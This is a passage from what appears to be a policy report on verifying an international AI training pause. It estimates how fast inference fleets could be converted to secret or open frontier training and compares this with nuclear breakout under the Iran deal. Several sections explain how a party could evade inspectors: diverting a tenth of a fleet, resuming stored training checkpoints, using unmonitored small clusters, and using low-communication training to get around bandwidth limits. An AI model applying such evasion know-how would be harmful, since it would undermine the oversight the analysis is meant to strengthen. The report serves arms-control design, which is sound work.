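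Very large sites would take less time. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is the largest in the world, and its owner planned to expand it to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At that size, and with a factor of 0.9, it could match Grok 4's total in about 15 days. China has only three of the 60 largest sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents if Colossus 2's planned expansion is complete. A site of that size would need about seven months to match Grok 4's total. China would therefore have to rely more than the United States on joining sites together, or accept a longer run.

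### The input that matters most

The conversion factor is the most important input because it ranges ninetyfold, from about 0.01 under a strict bandwidth limit to 0.9 with the full backend network. The share of the fleet that the owner diverts might vary tenfold. Utilisation could plausibly vary fivefold, from 20% to 100% of the 16-bit peak, if MIRI's assumption is the top of the range. The number of chips is better known than any of these. Epoch AI's high estimate for OpenAI's fleet is less than twice its low estimate.

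A pause agreement can influence the two inputs with the widest ranges, but in an open breakout it would lose its influence over both. A company that converted all of its 3.5 million H100-equivalents on an ordinary frontend network would need a week of computing to match the compute used to train Grok 4. If it secretly diverted a tenth of them, it would need ten weeks with no bandwidth limit, or between 1.5 and 15 years under a working one. Secretly training a frontier model from scratch on monitored chips therefore looks impractical as long as the limit holds.

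Smaller runs would take far less time. With the same tenth of the fleet, the company would pass 10^24 FLOP in 26 hours at a factor of 0.1 and in 11 days at 0.01. It would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit MIRI's draft sets for further training of an existing model, in a tenth of that time. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at 0.01, a tenth of the fleet could supply that in under two months. Slowing the network is therefore a strong defence against secret runs of Grok 4's size but a weak one against runs near the treaty's thresholds, where inspectors would have to notice that chips had been diverted.

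### Counting reinforcement learning in tokens

The formula suits pretraining. For reinforcement learning, where most of the chips generate rollouts, tokens are a better measure of a fleet's capacity.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated at the end of 2025. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and the researchers adjusted the estimate to match 111 benchmark tests on real hardware. The result depends heavily on how much text the model has in its context. The last column is based on the chips' combined capacity of about 8.6 million H100-equivalents.

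| Length of prompt | World's GB200 and GB300 chips | Per million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | 2.3 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 700 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 58 million |

Long software tasks resemble the last row. Even at that rate, a tenth of a fleet of one million chips could generate 5.8 million tokens per second, or 15 trillion in 30 days, which is about as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Diverting a tenth of a fleet would therefore supply a modest amount of compute for pretraining but a very large amount for reinforcement learning.

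Li found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Newer chips have gained more in memory and links than in arithmetic. So a fleet's text output is a poor guide to how fast it could pretrain a model.

### What users would lose

Operators had little spare inference capacity in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that global capacity to generate tokens was growing 3.4 times a year while demand grew about tenfold. The demand figures are rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% during the year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* mentions developers' complaints about usage limits and blocked third-party tools, which are consistent with a shortage of chips.

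If a fleet is full, diverting a tenth of it takes away a tenth of the service. At a growth rate of 3.4 times a year, a tenth of the fleet is about a month's growth, so users would get roughly the service they had a month earlier. An operator could spread the loss by tightening limits on free accounts or by answering easy questions with a smaller model. An operator could not hide the conversion of the whole fleet, because it would end the service.

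A fleet with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare chips at night. Public data on this are scarce, but in early 2025 DeepSeek published a day's figures for its V3 and R1 service, which used 278 servers at the peak and about 227 on average. DeepSeek routinely moved the spare servers to research and training at night. On average, 18% of the peak fleet was free. The same share of 3.5 million H100-equivalents would be about 640,000, which at a factor of 0.8 could supply 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over five weeks without reducing service to users. A service with customers on every continent would have less to spare than DeepSeek, because its demand varies less over the day.

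Racks that are already serving users may also have spare capacity. In Epoch AI's simplified model of a GB200 rack, generating a thousand tokens for each user takes 868 milliseconds to read the weights, regardless of the number of users, plus half a millisecond per user. The total is 1.09 seconds with 435 users and 1.30 seconds with 869. An operator with 435 users on each rack could therefore move everyone onto half of the racks, and answers would take only 20% longer. Real racks are slower than this, and long prompts fill them much sooner, at about 130 users when each prompt has 25,000 tokens. How full operators keep their racks is not public. If they keep them well below full so that answers come faster, they could divert a substantial part of a fleet to training, and users would notice only somewhat slower answers.

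The reserve of spare chips would be largest on the first day of a pause, when the chips used for training fell idle. For OpenAI, that might be half of its compute. If demand kept growing tenfold a year, it would double in under four months, enough to use up a doubling of inference capacity. Demand may well grow more slowly once models stop improving. The reserve would then last longer, and its owner could use it for training without cutting service.

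The cost of diverting inference chips to training is unlikely to deter a government. A million H100-equivalents would cost $1.4 billion for 30 days at $2 per hour each, roughly the rate Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, so the 30 days would cost less than half of what Anthropic spends in a month.

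## How long a breakout would take

A large fleet could supply the computation to train a frontier model in a week or two, but its owner must also prepare the fleet beforehand and refine the model afterwards. The total duration matters because other states need time to notice and respond. Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem, and the 2015 deal with Iran is the best-known agreement built around a target for breakout time.

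### The one-year target in the Iran deal

For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, and centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise its share of uranium-235. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), breakout time depends on the capacity of the centrifuges, how much uranium the country starts with, and how enriched that uranium is.

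The Washington Institute, a think tank, calculates the breakout time for an example uranium programme that can do 6,000 units of separating work a year. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 17.7 units, so the programme makes about 338 kg a year. That contains 305 kg of uranium-235, enough for 12 bombs at 25 kg each, so the breakout time is one month. The calculation assumes that nothing breaks down.

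Breakout time depends heavily on the starting stock. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of enriching it to 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran had nearly a bomb's worth of 20% uranium and was running more than 10,000 centrifuges, which put it two to three months from breakout. The 2015 deal limited it to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for enrichment and 300 kg of uranium gas at 3.67%, which raised the breakout time to about 12 months.

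American negotiators had instructions to reach a breakout time of one year and hold it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could loosen one limit in return for tightening the other, for example by allowing Iran more uranium but fewer centrifuges.

The one-year figure covered only declared sites, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran later exceeded the deal's limits, and by 2022 an American official put the breakout time at as little as a week. According to the Congressional Research Service, returning to the deal would no longer have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges.

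### A two-to-three-year target for AI

A proposal from September 2026 takes the same approach to an AI pause. It would cap AI at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal defines these as an AI's ability to improve itself without human help or to enable attacks with biological weapons. The body overseeing the pause could lengthen the breakout time by letting each party hold fewer chips or by ordering the destruction of the most capable weights. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the body would tighten the limits to compensate.

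The target is long because forecasts of AI progress are poor. The proposal aims for a true breakout time of at least one year, since governments and international bodies react slowly. A breakout forecast to take three years might take only one year, which would still be tolerable, but a breakout forecast to take one year might take only four months. The proposal describes any such threshold as somewhat arbitrary. It also puts fully self-improving AI only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing AI at its present level would miss the target. It therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

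In the analogy with nuclear breakout, chips resemble centrifuges because they determine how fast the work goes, and trained weights resemble enriched uranium because most of the effort is already in them. But the Iran deal reduced Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium, while a pause that keeps the inference service running leaves the chips and weights in place. To make a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, take two years, an agreement would have to limit a party to 33,000 H100-equivalents, assuming 30% utilisation and a conversion factor of 0.8. That is about 1% of the estimated fleet that serves OpenAI's users.

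Uranium is also easier to count and remove than model weights. A party could copy its weights onto a few disks before handing over the originals, and nobody could be sure that it hadn't. Inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb takes, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. Enriching one kilogram of uranium does not speed up enriching the next, whereas a capable model can help write the training software and find better methods for its successor. If that help is substantial, a breakout time calculated from chips alone will be too long.

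The period after breakout also differs. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that Iran would need several months or longer to turn enriched uranium into a weapon, and describes it as very unlikely that Iran would break out to build only one bomb. A converted inference fleet could start running thousands of copies of its new model the day training ends.

The September proposal points out that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore cut off new chips more easily than centrifuge parts, though this would not affect chips already installed.

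### The steps of a conversion

No published study has timed the conversion of an inference fleet to training, so the times below are rough estimates, based partly on how long similar work has taken. The middle column assumes an experienced developer with suitable hardware. The next column assumes a team that has only served models on its chips and lacks a fast network.

| Step | Well prepared | Badly prepared | Possible in advance? |
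|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting the software | Hours to days | 3 to 12 months | Mostly |
| Refitting the network | None, or days | 1 to 6 months | Partly, by stockpiling parts |
| Loading the data | Hours | Days | Collecting and cleaning it, yes |
| Testing the cluster | About a week | 1 to 2 months | Only on a small scale |
| Main run | Weeks | Months to years | No |
| Later refinement | 2 to 4 weeks | 2 to 4 months | Tasks and example answers, yes |

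A developer that already trains and serves models on the same chips can switch them between the two uses quickly. DeepSeek switched some of its servers every night, so each switch can have taken hours at most. Its reported failures to train on Huawei's chips suggest that the work can take much longer on less familiar hardware. A party that wrote its training software during the pause could test it on a cluster of up to 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, though some faults appear only on thousands of chips.

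The time needed to build a whole data centre is an upper limit on the time needed to install the network. xAI reported that it built the first Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and Epoch AI usually estimates three to six months for installing purchased chips. An inference fleet already has racks, power and cooling, so adding switches and cables should take less time if the parts are at hand. Ordering the parts after the breakout could take much longer, especially under sanctions.

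Loading the data is quick. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 60 TB, or 60 GB per rack across 1,000 racks. Even at 10 MB per second per rack, loading would take 100 minutes.

Testing takes longer because ordinary training is sensitive to faults. A chip failure stops the whole run until the operator replaces the faulty part or restarts without it, whereas during inference it takes only one copy of the model offline. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A fleet of 1,600 Vera Rubin racks has seven times as many GPUs, so at the same failure rate per chip it would be interrupted every 26 minutes. Meta's chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time, because its engineers had automated most of the recovery. An inference operator will already have found many of its faulty chips, but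 it will not have tested the backend network under load.

The first three steps can run at the same time, so only the slowest of them adds to the total. Testing, the main run and refinement mostly have to follow one another.

### Why more chips stop helping

A fleet of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks has enough compute to process all of DeepSeek-V3's training text in about four hours. But at ten seconds per step, each batch would hold about 10 billion tokens, far too many to train a good model.

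A batch is a sample of the training text, so the gradient computed from it is an estimate. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate more accurate, so the optimizer can take bigger steps and needs half as many. Above what is called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good and extra text brings much less benefit. The run still has to take its steps one after another, because each gradient depends on the weights that the previous step produced.

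Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with two equations. For a batch of B tokens and a critical batch size C,

text needed = minimum text × (1 + B/C)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + C/B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum amount of text and twice the minimum number of steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) calls this a roughly optimal compromise between time and computation. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) instead defines the critical batch size as the point where a run takes 20% more steps than ideal scaling predicts, which makes it about a fifth as large as under the first definition.

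Bergsma and colleagues concluded from about 400 trained models that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text and hardly depends on model size. Their fit predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT, an older language model trained on 85 billion tokens. This agrees fairly well with the results of an earlier project, which used large batches to cut BERT's training time from three days to 76 minutes but gained nothing by doubling the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens.

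The same fit gives a critical batch size of about 120 million tokens for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The table treats 14.8 trillion tokens as the minimum amount of text and assumes two seconds per step, which is close to the 2.1 seconds that *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) calculates for a 70-billion-weight model on H100s.

| Batch size | Text needed | Steps | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|
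| 12 million tokens | 16 trillion tokens | 1.4 million | 31 days |
| 120 million tokens | 30 trillion | 250,000 | 6 days |
| 1.2 billion tokens | 163 trillion | 140,000 | 3 days |

Going from the second row to the third takes ten times as many chips and saves less than three days. An owner could instead use extra chips to make each step faster, by splitting each copy of the model across more chips. In Min's simulation, using eight times as many chips this way made a 70-billion-weight model train 3.75 times faster, and adding more chips after that didn't help. The same speedup would shorten the six-day run to about a day and a half, but it would take nearly a million H100s. Beyond that number, extra chips would hardly speed up a run of this size.

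These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The largest model in *Power Lines* had 3.3 billion weights, and the study compared six or more batch sizes only on runs of up to about 140 billion tokens, a hundredth of what DeepSeek used. The theory is also disputed. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that its original form no longer fits current pretraining, while *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) keeps the basic pattern, in which the number of steps falls much more slowly once the batch grows past a certain size.

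*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that, with H100s and a three-month deadline, data movement starts to reduce chips' efficiency in runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. It also calculates that runs much above 10^31 FLOP are impossible in that time with any number of chips, because even the fastest signals between chips take microseconds and a run needs a great many of them in sequence.

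In their simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time allowed. The shortest efficient run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then take 91 days × √(5 × 10^26 / 2 × 10^28), or about two weeks. The American inference fleet has enough capacity for such a run in two days, but two weeks is more realistic.

This result is purely theoretical and very sensitive to its assumptions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of only 4 million tokens. If batches can grow much faster with the size of the run, as some evidence suggests, their limit rises by three to five orders of magnitude. The run would then take hours instead of two weeks, unless the number of chips limited it first.

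A shortage of good text would make a breakout take longer. A developer can train on the same text repeatedly, but Min found that smaller batches then give better models, which means more training steps. In an extreme example, training a 70-billion-weight model on the same 10 trillion tokens about 214 times would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s, and using more chips to enlarge the batch would make the model worse. Min offers the figure only as an illustration, since the experiments went no further than 1.5 billion weights and 3 billion tokens of distinct text. A party attempting breakout would stop far earlier and accept a somewhat worse model.

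### Starting from weights the party already holds

A party that already has a strong model can skip the longest stage and go straight to reinforcement learning. At five minutes per training step, roughly Prime Intellect's pace with GLM-5, a thousand steps would take three and a half days. A full project takes longer because developers try several recipes and fix problems along the way. INTELLECT-2 took two weeks, and INTELLECT-3 took two months.

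Extra chips help here only up to a point. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that rollout generation time can grow more slowly than batch size, which favours large batches, but that reinforcement learning has a critical batch size too.

How much a party would gain from a breakout is harder to predict than how long the breakout would take. The best models in service have had far more reinforcement learning than the model that the INTELLECT-2 run barely improved, so a large advance might require a new base model. But if the pause interrupted a large training run, the party could store the unfinished model and its training state and resume later, which might give it a better starting point than the model it serves. A run that was 90% complete would need only the last tenth of its computation. Inspectors who checked chips but not stored files would miss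 this.

### Time to detect, decide and respond

Other states have to detect the breakout, agree on what it means and act before the model is ready. Experts on Iran's nuclear program disagree about how long that takes. JINSA (2022), an American security think tank, warned that a breakout time below two months could be too short for the United States and its partners. According to Iran International's *US Officials*, Robert Einhorn, a former State Department arms-control official, thought six months would be enough to respond to an open breakout, by military means if necessary. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal wanted a breakout time of a year.

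The next table applies these figures to an open breakout that ends in a new model the size of Grok 4. Both cases are illustrative. In the fast case, a developer has secretly prepared its software and data and converts a single site of 1.4 million H100-equivalents with a full backend network. The computation alone would take 15 days, but training with batches of half the critical size requires 50% more text, which brings the total to about three weeks. In the slow case, a team with no experience of training on its chips converts 200,000 H100-equivalents and has to refit the network. At 20% utilisation and a conversion factor of 0.9, its main run takes a little over five months.

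| Stage after the announcement | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Software, network and data | 2 days | 6 months |
| Testing | 1 week | 2 months |
| Main run | 3 weeks | 5 months |
| Refinement | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Total | About 7 weeks | About 16 months |
| Left after a two-month response | Nothing | 14 months |
| Left after a six-month response | Nothing | 10 months |

In the fast case, the party may have spent half a year preparing, but other states would see only the last seven weeks. A response that took two months would come about a week after the model was ready. Other states could stop the party in time only if they had agreed in advance what to do, up to and including an attack on the data centre. If the party refined its existing weights instead of training a new model, they would have only about four weeks' warning.

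The slow case leaves time for negotiation and sanctions, even if decisions are slow. But refining existing weights would shorten it from 16 months to 11, or less if the team got its software working before the network was ready. The team would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft within eight hours of starting the main run, or in about 45 minutes in the fast case. That is too soon for anyone to respond before the limit is passed, so the limit works by making a violation unmistakable, and a response would have to come before the model becomes dangerous.

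In a secret breakout, detection takes up most of the available time. If a bandwidth limit worked, a company that diverted a tenth of its fleet might need more than a year to match the computation used to train Grok 4, which would give inspectors many chances to notice. They might have only one or two chances to notice a reinforcement learning run that lasted a few weeks.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with this by matching its inspections to the type of material. According to a glossary on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month for fresh material that a state could use directly in a bomb, three months for the same kind of material once irradiated, and a year for material that needs further processing. These goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA assumes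 that the state has already built its secret facilities, tested the process and made the other components, according to a text from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

The same caution applied to AI would mean assuming that the training software already exists. Inspectors would then have to detect diversion within days at a site with a fast backend network, which in practice requires continuous monitoring. If a site needs months of rewiring before it can train a large model, monthly visits might be enough to catch the rewiring, but not to catch reinforcement learning that the racks can run without it.

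## How the risk changes in the years after a pause begins

All the breakout times so far assume today's chips and algorithms. A pause could last years, and in that time chips will fail, engineers will find ways to train and serve models with less compute, and inspectors should get better equipment. Some of these changes reduce how much training an inference fleet could do, and others increase it. The net effect depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve and whether owners may buy new chips.

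### The first months

An inference fleet is probably easiest to convert just after a pause begins. The newly idle training clusters could resume work quickly, and the engineers who ran them are still around. Monitoring is also at its weakest then. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. MIRI's draft gives owners 120 days just to get their chips into declared facilities.

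A tenth of OpenAI's estimated inference fleet would need about ten weeks to match the compute used to train Grok 4 if bandwidth were unlimited, and about 18 months if each rack were limited to 10 MB per second. The ten-week figure applies until the limit is installed and tested, so a party that intended to cheat would benefit from starting as soon as the pause began.

Governments could avoid much of this problem by developing the equipment before they sign an agreement. Plan A's timetable allows time for that, since its deal with China comes only around the end of the decade. If governments adopted a pause in a hurry, for instance after an accident, they would have to start with whatever equipment they had.

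### How long chips last

There is little public evidence on how fast a large inference fleet loses chips over many years. One clue is the 419 interruptions that Meta counted while training Llama 3.1 405B. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 17% of its chips a year. Meta traced somewhat more than half of the interruptions to the GPUs, which lowers the figure to about 10%, and some of those GPUs presumably worked again after a restart or repair. A loss of 10% a year is therefore a reasonable assumption, though perhaps high for young chips.

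It is harder to predict how long old chips will stay in use. The big cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years, but owners often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, a five-year-old chip uses about four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work, so an owner with a limited power supply has good reason to scrap it. If the agreement bans new chips, that reason disappears, and the owner will probably run the old ones until they fail.

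The current stock of chips is also very young. If computing capacity has grown 2.6 times a year, as Li estimates, about 60% of it is less than a year old and 85% is less than two. If chips wear out at a certain age instead of failing at a steady rate, the stock would hardly shrink for several years and would then shrink quickly. Negotiators shouldn't rely on ageing to reduce capacity much in the early years of a pause.

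Scattered failures would make conversion slightly harder. If 10% of the working GPUs failed each year, an average rack of 72 would have about 43 left after five years, and the owner might have to move parts between racks before training a large model.

### Replacing and adding chips

An agreement could ban new chips, allow them only as replacements, or let the stock grow. The effect of allowing replacements depends on what the agreement measures. Capacity stays constant if owners may replace a failed chip only with one of equal speed, but rises if the agreement caps electricity instead. Suppose owners replace a tenth of the fleet each year, measured by power, and each year's new chips do 1.34 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. After five years, the fleet would have 1.7 times its original capacity on the same electricity. A cap on the number of chips could allow even more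 growth, because one Rubin GPU is equivalent to nearly nine H100s at 8 bits.

One way to close this gap is to restrict chip design. *Article VIII* of an example treaty, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would put the design of faster or more efficient AI chips under international control, along with advances in manufacturing them. Factories could still make AI chips under monitoring. The treaty's rules are more cautious about the equipment in those factories, because chips last only a few years, but a country that built up a chip industry and then withdrew from the treaty could keep making them for many years.

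Without any limit, AI computing capacity would grow rapidly, but probably more slowly than in the recent past. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to another AI scenario, projects that the world's AI data centres will grow twelvefold, from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. It expects the yearly growth factor to fall from 2.2 now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because the industry can't get enough of the machines that print advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts a slowdown, estimating that each further tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

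Replacing failed chips could also make a fleet less convertible. If owners replaced every failed chip with one designed only for inference, 41% of the fleet would be unable to train large models after five years, with no loss of service. Those chips could still generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Read literally, the restriction on more efficient designs in *Article VIII* would also restrict new inference-only chips, so combining the two measures would require an exemption.

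### Cheaper serving

Operators need fewer chips each year to give users the same service. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the yearly fall in price at 98% for tokens and 30% for chips per FLOP. Cheaper chips therefore explain only a small part of the fall in token prices, and other factors account for roughly a thirtyfold improvement each year.

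Much of the fall in inference prices would probably stop during a pause. Part of it comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and those models have to be trained. Competition also lowers prices, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. Improvements in serving software could continue, since they don't change the model's weights.

Suppose that serving still becomes 30% more efficient each year, which is only a guess. If demand stayed flat, after five years the operator could serve everyone with 27% of the original fleet. If it lost 10% of its remaining chips each year and replaced none, it would still have 59% of the fleet, so more than half of the surviving chips would be spare. The operator could train on them without any user noticing. This reserve is much larger than DeepSeek's, which averaged 18% of its peak fleet.

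But growing demand could use up the spare chips. If demand only doubled over the five years, the operator would need 54% of the original fleet and have almost nothing to spare. An agreement could instead cut the permitted fleet each year to match demand. This would require a reliable measure of demand, because an operator that wanted to keep its chips could inflate the figures with longer answers or generous free accounts.

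More efficient serving doesn't change how much pretraining the fleet could do after an open breakout, because the party could then stop serving users altogether. It does help with reinforcement learning, because the same chips can generate more rollouts.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay, estimates the trend at about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Image recognition improved at a similar pace. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on a standard test halved every nine months because of better algorithms, a gain of about 2.5 times a year.

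*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes two effects of falling training costs. More actors can afford to train a model of a given performance (the "access effect"), and each actor can reach higher performance. A pause stops compliant developers from using the gains to train better models, but it does not reduce the access effect. With each year of progress, a party could therefore reach the same result with a smaller part of its fleet.

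Whether a threefold yearly gain would continue during a pause depends partly on where past gains came from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes them to a fairly short list of innovations, including mixture-of-experts designs, which account for a factor of two or three. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that a study behind this list tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. If most of the gains came from a few big discoveries, progress during a pause might stall for years and then jump. A pause would slow progress more predictably if the gains came from dozens of small refinements, because progress would then depend on many teams having plenty of chips for experiments.

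A pause would obstruct discoveries like the one in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The post on algorithmic progress suggests that this mistake lasted for years probably because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. MIRI's draft would make such a series illegal. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* argues more generally that new algorithms require compute for experiments, so past gains might not have happened if compute had not grown.

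However, nobody would monitor small experiments on clusters of up to 16 H100s, and the models still in service could do some of the research. *Situational Awareness* argues that automated researchers could bring gains of five or more orders of magnitude in a year. That figure is speculative and presumably requires a leading developer's chips for experiments, but it means a threefold gain is not an upper limit.

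An agreement could also restrict the research itself. *Article VIII* would cover improvements to the methods behind frontier models, and it lists distributed training methods separately. Restricting distributed training is important for conversion because low-communication training can partly get around a bandwidth limit. Enforcing such rules would be difficult. The nearest American precedent is the law on nuclear secrets, and its limits are still uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the restriction was constitutional.

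Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project expects this to slow progress somewhat, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can copy immediately. The effect may be weak, since Google and its competitors kept investing in research after Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

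There is no good basis for a precise forecast. A yearly gain of 30% seems a fair central guess for a pause that strictly limits experiments. The gain could be 5% if research restrictions also work, or threefold if they fail.

### Skills and inspectors

Training skills may fade during a long pause. Some of the knowledge, such as which faults to expect when thousands of chips work together, is in people's heads, and those people will take other jobs. In the worked example of breakout, a well-prepared developer needed seven weeks and a badly prepared one needed 16 months, although much of that gap came from fleet size and networking. A company that disbanded its training team would move towards the slower case.

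A state that planned from the start to break the agreement would presumably keep its team together. It could practise on the small runs that the agreement allows and use AI models already in use to write and debug the training software. Fading skills are therefore probably only a minor obstacle for such a state, though a real one for companies that comply at first and later change their minds.

Monitoring should improve as the equipment matures and inspectors learn what ordinary inference traffic looks like, but it could get worse if budgets shrink or political interest fades. These changes are too uncertain to put into a formula, but the main changes, in chips and algorithms, are easy to combine.

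### A simple yearly estimate

Effective capacity is the amount of training a fleet could do, measured in terms of the algorithms available when the pause began. As a rough rule,

effective capacity this year = last year's × share of chips retained × algorithmic gain

If the fleet loses 10% of its chips in the first year and algorithms become 30% better, it could do 1 × 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times as much as at the start. The table continues the calculation, assuming no chips are replaced.

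| Yearly algorithmic gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Threefold | 2.7 | 20 | 143 | 21,000 |

Algorithmic progress of about 11% a year would offset a 10% annual loss of chips, since 0.9 × 1.11 is almost exactly 1. Historically, progress has been much faster, so a ban on new chips reduces the danger over time only if the pause also slows algorithmic progress to a small fraction of its past speed.

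The next table compares the effects of different rules for new chips after five years. The last row uses Europe 2031's twelvefold growth in power and ignores improvements in performance per watt, so it is an underestimate.

| Rule for new chips | Size of stock | With 5% yearly gain | With 30% | With threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0.59 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 143 |
| Replacements of equal speed | 1 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 243 |
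| Replacements under a power cap | 1.7 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 420 |
| Free growth | 12 | 16 | 46 | 3,000 |

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the result by a factor of nearly 200, compared with about 20 for the choice of rule. The company that secretly diverts a tenth of its fleet under a bandwidth limit of 10 MB per second, for example, initially needs 18 months to match Grok 4. After five years without new chips, it would need about two years if algorithms improve by 5% a year, eight months if they improve by 30%, and four days if they improve threefold. The four-day figure is too short to take literally, because the steps of a training run have to happen in sequence.

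A working limit of 10 MB per second cuts a modern fleet's conversion factor from about 0.8 to 0.1, an eightfold reduction. If algorithms improve by 30% a year and no new chips are added, they would take 13 years to cancel that out. Getting the limit in place quickly would then matter much more than anything that happens to the fleet in the following decade. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would cancel it out in about two years.

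An agreement could keep effective capacity constant by shrinking the fleet as algorithms improve. If algorithms improved by 30% a year, the fleet would have to shrink to 27% of its original size after five years, which might be bearable if serving models also came to need less compute. If they improved threefold a year, the fleet would have to shrink to 0.4%, which would practically end the service.

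If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the inference fleet would no longer be the main problem after five years. One of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored can perform about 10^24 FLOP in two years. After five years of such gains, that would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms, half of what was used to train Grok 4. Ordinary computers and phones would also begin to pose a risk. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. The same gains would reduce that to 0.02 to 0.04%.

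The rule is crude because it assumes that new algorithms work equally well on old chips and in a converted fleet, and that the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as fast as the compute needed for an ordinary one. It also leaves out better low-communication methods, which would raise the conversion factor.

### The dispute over Plan A's growing stock

Under Plan A, the stock of chips grows much faster than in the table's last row. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, criticised the plan for this in July 2026. Its *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with structures made of dry tinder. If the deal collapses, the race resumes with far more chips than before.

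The feared outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors at an increasing pace. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's figures, in which compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2034 and by about 0.2 a year from then until 2040. Compute therefore grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 (2.1 orders) and roughly another 100-fold by 2040 (1.9 orders). Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion five times faster.

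Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave a lower figure in an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He guessed that ten times the compute would make research about three times faster. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
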